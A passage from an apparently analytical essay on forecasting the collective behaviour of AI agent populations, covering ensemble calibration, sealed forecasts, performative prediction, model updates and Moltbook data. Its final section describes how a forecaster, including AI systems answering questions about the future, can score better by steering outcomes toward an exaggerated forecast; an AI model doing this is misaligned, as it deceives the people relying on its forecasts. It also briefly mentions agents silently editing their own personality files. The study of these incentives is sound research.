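This can happen when a simulation contains the right influences but makes them too weak. Suppose news explains 10% of the variance in simulated support, and chance explains the rest. Averaging many runs removes the chance variation and leaves the effect of the news. That average has a correlation of √0.10, or about 0.32, with any one run. If the same news explains 36% of the variance in the real population, the average has a correlation of 0.6 with real outcomes. Simulated agents that answer too randomly, or react too little to what they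 read, could produce this pattern.

The forecaster can use past cases to correct for this. In this example, if the total variance is the same in both populations, real support moves 1.9 times as far from its usual level as the ensemble average does, so multiplying the predicted deviations by 1.9 would improve the forecasts.

The evidence from climate is mixed, however. Weisheimer and colleagues report that most, but not all, of the seasonal forecasting systems in one comparison showed the signal-to-noise paradox for a major pattern of North Atlantic winter weather. A few winters contributed most of the effect, it was absent in the middle of the twentieth century, and its cause is unresolved. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (Roberts, 2024) found signs of the paradox in forecasts from 80 starting dates, but not in smaller ensembles of the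 same model from 3,120 dates. A forecaster with a few dozen agent populations could easily see the paradox by chance.

### When a deployment happens only once

An operator who launches a population of agents sees one outcome, which is too little to test a probability. Even ten cases may mislead. If the true probability of outcome A is 0.7 in every case, a forecast of 0.7 will score worse than a forecast of 0.5 in 15% of sets of ten cases and tie with it in another 20%. The expected advantage of the 0.7 forecast reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent cases.

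Forecasters therefore need many comparable cases, such as separate communities, different posts or different starting dates. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) contains 78 days of daily data from the agent network. Forecasts of activity a week ahead could start on 71 different days, but neighbouring forecasts cover mostly the same week, and the record contains only 11 full weeks that do not overlap. Treating all 71 forecasts as independent would make the horizon look much more certain than it is. Itkin resampled whole questions because the agents and rounds within one discussion are not independent either.

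Combining communities with different base rates can also create false skill, so each community needs its own baseline. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time in half of the communities and 10% of the time in the others. A forecaster who gives each community its usual frequency has a skill of 0.64 relative to the overall average of 50%, without predicting any change.

In tests on past events, forecasters may also adjust their methods until they fit the known outcomes, and the training data of a language model used in the simulation may include those outcomes. A sealed forecast avoids both problems because the forecaster records the prediction and the scoring rule before the outcome exists. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) sealed forecasts of average behaviour in agent populations before starting the runs that would test them. Itkin likewise fixed the models,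 baselines and main comparisons before collecting any answers to the 24 statements.

Sealing forecasts works only if the forecaster reports all of them. Someone who tests 20 worthless methods at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work, if the tests are independent. If the forecaster publishes a checksum of each forecast file in advance, others can later verify that the file hasn't changed, and can use the full list of checksums to see whether any forecasts are missing.

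## Forecasts that change behaviour and rules that change over time

AI agents and their owners can read a forecast and act on it, whereas publishing a weather forecast does not change the weather. The rules governing agents' behaviour also change, because companies keep replacing models, editing instructions and adding tools, while the physics of the air will be the same next year. Either difference can ruin a forecast even if small errors never grow.

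### Forecasts that agents can read

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority changes what people do, and so changes the outcome (recounted in the survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). Some forecasts defeat themselves, as when a traffic service reports a clear road and drivers fill it. Others fulfil themselves, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently.

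In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied prices, and Herbert Simon did so in a paper on election forecasts. All three argued that a public forecast can account for its own effect and still come true.

Suppose the published forecast is a single number p, the share of agents predicted to act, and let R(p) be the share that acts after reading it. At p = 0 the actual share cannot be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be higher. If R(p) changes without jumps, it must therefore equal p for some p from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that value comes true.

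Finding that value is harder than proving it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how much readers believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

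Forecasters of AI agents can measure more of R than economists could. A forecast is text, so an experimenter can put "40% of agents will buy" into a prompt, vary the number and record what the agent does. This measures only the agent's direct reaction to the forecast, but agents then react to one another. In the earlier example of agents that each look at two others, interaction multiplies small shifts by about 3.5. If each extra percentage point in the forecast directly lowers an agent's chance of supporting a proposal by 0.4 points, it lowers support in the whole population by about 1.4 points.

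### When updating makes the forecast worse

A forecaster who doesn't know R might publish the last outcome as the next forecast. Suppose a forecast of p produces an actual share of 1.25 − 1.5p, with limits at 0 and 1. A forecast of 50% comes true, but a forecaster who starts at 55% gets the following results.

| Published forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|
| 55.0% | 42.5% |
| 42.5% | 61.25% |
| 61.25% | 33.1% |
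| 33.1% | 75.3% |
| 75.3% | 12.0% |
| 12.0% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

The error grows by half each time until the share reaches its limits, and the forecasts then alternate between 0% and 100%. The forecaster's updates cause this growth, although it looks like sensitive dependence. If the forecaster published 55% every time, the share would stay at 42.5%.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated refitting converges. When the forecast is a single number scored by squared error, refitting converges from any starting point if a change in the forecast always moves the actual share by at most a fixed fraction, below one, of that change. For example, if the actual share is 0.75 − 0.5p, where p is the forecast, a first forecast of 55% is followed by 47.5% and then 51.25%, and the error halves each time. For models with many adjustable numbers,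 the score must also be smooth and curve strongly enough around its best value. The researchers showed that refitting can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing.

More cautious updates would make the forecasts in the table converge on 50%. If the forecaster moves only halfway from the old forecast to the outcome, 55% becomes 48.75%, and each further update leaves the forecast a quarter as far from 50% as before. Caution does not help if agents follow the forecast too strongly. If the share is 1.5p − 0.25, a forecast of 55% produces a share of 57.5%. Repeated updates, however small, then raise the forecast to 100%, where it is correct only because it pushed the population there.

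The 1954 argument also fails if R jumps. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 50% and 0 otherwise, so no single forecast can come true. Human crowds may rarely react this abruptly, because people have different thresholds for acting. Thousands of copies of one model with the same prompt could share a threshold, so R may come closer to jumping in agent populations.

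A forecaster can still achieve calibration by choosing forecasts at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that this is always possible and that efficient methods exist for finding such forecasts. In the example with the jump, the forecaster could publish 49% half the time and 51% the other half. The event always happens after a forecast of 49% and never after one of 51%. A reliability diagram that groups the two forecasts together would show that the event happened 50% of the time when forecast at about 50%.

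Perdomo proved that calibrated forecasts can have no skill, meaning that they explain none of the variance in outcomes that they help to cause. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, a 2026 paper, proves that certain learning methods reach a stable state however strongly outcomes respond to predictions. In a stable state, no other forecast would do better on the data that the current forecasts produce, but the current forecasts can still be inaccurate.

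### Forecasts that nobody acts on

Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between private and public forecasts helps identify forecasts that won't change the behaviour they predict. A private forecast has no effect on events, so a forecaster can seal it and later score it against the outcome, like a weather forecast. A public forecast has no effect either if nobody has a reason to react to it. For example, few agents would change their behaviour on learning that messages will average 80 words next week.

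But even a private forecast can change the outcome once someone acts on it. An operator who learns that cheating has an 80% chance of spreading will probably intervene, and if the intervention works, the forecast will look wrong. The forecaster could instead predict what will happen if nobody intervenes, and score only the cases where nobody did, but those would mostly be the cases that looked safe. A fair test needs some cases where the stakes are low enough to decide at random whether the operator intervenes.

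### How much an update changes

A meteorologist can test a new weather model on a storm from 1980 because the same physical laws applied then. But an agent population may run on different models from one month to the next, and several studies from 2026 indicate how much this can affect its collective behaviour.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

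The OpenAI comparison mixes model size with model generation, since the Nano models are smaller than the Minis and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among the Minis alone, cooperation still fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then to 6.3%. But all 25 models scored similarly in games where players benefit from making matching choices, so some measurements may be more likely than others to remain accurate after an update.

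A newer model can also differ in ways that an average or a short test would miss. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Accurate forecasts for the first nine rounds would not have shown that cooperation would stop in the tenth.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated an earlier experiment with newer models and found more continuity. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Populations of 12 players then evolved, with successful types multiplying until one took over. As with the older models, aggressive strategies rarely won from an even start. A model's provider predicted the result better than its generation did.

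The two models behaved less alike when most players started out aggressive. With the plainest prompt and an even start, aggressive strategies took over in 4% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When two thirds of the players started out aggressive, the figures were 36% and 12%. An operator who tested the new model only from an even start would have concluded that almost nothing had changed. No sampling error was reported for the earlier experiment, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

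Changes smaller than a new model generation can also affect collective behaviour. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that modified variants of a model produced levels of cooperation over time that differed systematically from the original's. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could reach consensus on some networks without communication because it readily followed the majority. The open models needed either messages that everyone could read or a majority at the start.

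Near a tipping point, an update that has a barely measurable effect on each agent can change the collective outcome. In the formula for majority-following described earlier, suppose an update raises the majority force β from 0.9 to 1.1. An agent that sees 60% of the others choose one label then chooses it 60.8% of the time instead of 58.9%. That is enough to move the population from a near-even split to about 75% of agents with the same label.

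Updating some agents can also change the behaviour of the rest. Akkil and colleagues report that agents in their simulated towns behaved differently when some of the other agents ran different models than when every agent ran the same one. They published only one run per town, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a forecaster can't assume that agents will act as before just because their own model hasn't changed.

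Owners also change the rules in response to results. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each had a model and a general instruction, either selfish or collective, and could copy both from users whose agents earned more. When agents played in larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and everyone earned less. The researchers say their simulation shows where such imitation leads but does not predict how fast a real population would get there.

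### Records that go out of date

Model updates make long-run frequencies less reliable as baselines for forecasts. Suppose an event occurred in 10% of weeks under an old model and occurs in 40% under the new one. After 90 weeks of the first and 10 of the second, the expected overall frequency is 13%, which matches neither model's rate. A forecaster who then says 40% every week would have a skill of 0.23 over that baseline, only from knowing about the update. An estimate from just the 10 recent weeks avoids the bias but has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

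Past verification has the same weakness, because good calibration on last year's agents shows only that a forecasting method works for those agents. If models change every few months, the forecaster may never have time between changes to collect the hundred or so comparable cases needed to check calibration.

Unannounced updates can also limit how far ahead behaviour can be predicted. Suppose a population depends on five models, and the developer of each replaces it at random times, every six months on average. The chance that all five are still in place after four weeks is about 46%. A forecaster could reduce this uncertainty with access to the developers' release schedules, but not by measuring the agents' present state more precisely.

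Response functions also go out of date, but they are easier to update. Baumann and Starnini used 200 queries to estimate each probability. If a forecaster repeats those queries on a new model, a change of 10 percentage points is about twice the standard error. Checking 30 important situations this way takes only 6,000 queries. If the responses have changed, the forecaster needs to measure the full function again. Operators can often test a model before they deploy it.

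*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI agents inside organisations, applies a strict version of this rule. When a provider releases a new model version, the organisation suspends the affected agent, discards the record of its normal behaviour and builds a new one before letting it resume. Without this step, the monitor might raise false alarms or miss real problems. Nobody could impose such a pause on an open network where thousands of owners choose their own models.

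### What outsiders could see on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is the best-documented open network of this kind. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Agents typically joined by installing a file directing them to fetch and follow a list of instructions from Moltbook every 30 minutes. Moltbook's operators could therefore change the behaviour of much of its population by editing that one list.

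The researchers used archived copies of these instruction pages to date six changes. They attribute the largest swings in activity to these changes, including a shift from mass commenting to mass posting, when posts reached nearly 149,000 a day while comments fell below 10,000. A later redesign of the instructions halved daily posts. Limits that the software enforced took effect at once, but agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until the instructions listed it as an explicit step.

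Extrapolating from earlier activity would have missed these swings, but a forecaster who knew about the coming edits might have predicted their direction. The size of each effect is less certain because the new instructions were available to all agents at once, leaving no comparable group with the old ones. The network was also growing and attracting publicity at the time.

Agents on Moltbook had little influence on one another. Most post authors (91.4%) never returned to their own threads, and only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human networks. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply. That last figure may be too high, because the website's interface did not give access to all deeply nested comments, and the researchers collected only the 7,243 busiest posts again in full. If the pattern is real, a small difference in one agent's post would rarely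 have spread far, and agents would have behaved alike mainly because they shared instructions.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that agents' behaviour on Moltbook depended mainly on a personality file and very little on social feedback. An agent with permission to edit that file could change its own personality over time. Outsiders would see the resulting posts without knowing that the file had changed.

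It is also unclear how much of Moltbook's activity came from agents acting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) estimated that the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% at the peak before a temporary shutdown to 47.9% just after the restart. Posts about AI consciousness, which had attracted wide attention, came from agents with clear signs of human involvement. About three quarters of the agents first classed as autonomous later disappeared from the data, so the membership of the autonomous group changed too.

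People influenced the agents in several ways. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that owners' configuration files determined what agents believed and which topics they discussed. People also got around the check meant to admit only agents, and ran spam campaigns. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that people may imitate agents. The number of accounts may therefore be much larger than the number of independent decision-makers.

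Posting volume is weak evidence of who is behind an account. According to *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), the most active account published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or one every 3.4 minutes around the clock. That suggests automation, but a script could do it without a language model. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, likewise could not verify that autonomous agents wrote all the content.

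Researchers outside the company could see what accounts posted on Moltbook, but had no complete record of what each agent had read before posting. So when two agents made the same claim an hour apart, researchers could not tell whether one had copied the other, both had read the same news, or their owners had given them similar instructions. Each explanation implies a different forecast. Researchers also could not observe private prompts and memories, or reliably tell when an owner had switched models. Moltbook data can therefore support forecasts of total activity better than forecasts of how agents influence one another.

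### Steering instead of predicting

Rules that people can change make the behaviour of agent populations harder for outsiders to forecast, but they may also let an operator choose an outcome that nobody could have predicted.

In the earlier example, 1,000 agents all end up using one of two equally good names. If the operator sets 100 of them to start with the first name and the rest choose at random, that name's expected starting share is 55%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so it begins in the lead in more than 99.9% of runs. If the majority force is strong, the first name will nearly always win. The outcome's sensitivity to small differences in starting share makes the winner hard to predict, but it also lets the operator choose the winner by setting only a tenth of the agents.

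Palacio-Vera's model includes people who do whatever they expect others to do. In a population made up of such people, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even if it would have been wrong if kept private, so its accuracy depends more on the forecaster's credibility than on their knowledge.

Some forms of steering need almost no prediction. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call a system "governed" when one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. Such an organisation can use software to block crimes, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues did in their simulated town, without needing to know which agent would have committed one or when.

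Other interventions require a forecast of the second kind, because the operator has to know how agents will respond to a new rule. These responses can be easy to misjudge, as when agents on Moltbook ignored its advice on voting. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, beginning with simulations and gradually increasing the harm that a failure could do. This works best when withdrawing the rule reverses a bad outcome, but withdrawal may not do so in populations with several stable outcomes.

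Control is also weaker when it is divided. If two companies each try to make their own name win, the result depends on both plans, so each company must predict what the other will do. For everyone else, the companies' interventions are more rule changes made without notice.

A forecaster who can influence the outcome also has a reason to be dishonest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that such a forecaster can score well either by learning what will happen or by steering events toward something easier to predict. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes the same point about AI systems that answer questions about the future.

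Suppose publishing a forecast p gives an event a probability of 0.3 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is 60%, because publishing it makes the event 60% likely, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. If the forecaster publishes 100% instead, the event happens only 80% of the time, but the expected score improves to 0.20. The Brier score rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect the outcome, as with the weather, but here it rewards the most exaggerated forecast. An operator can remove that incentive by scoring forecasts that neither the agents nor their owners have seen.
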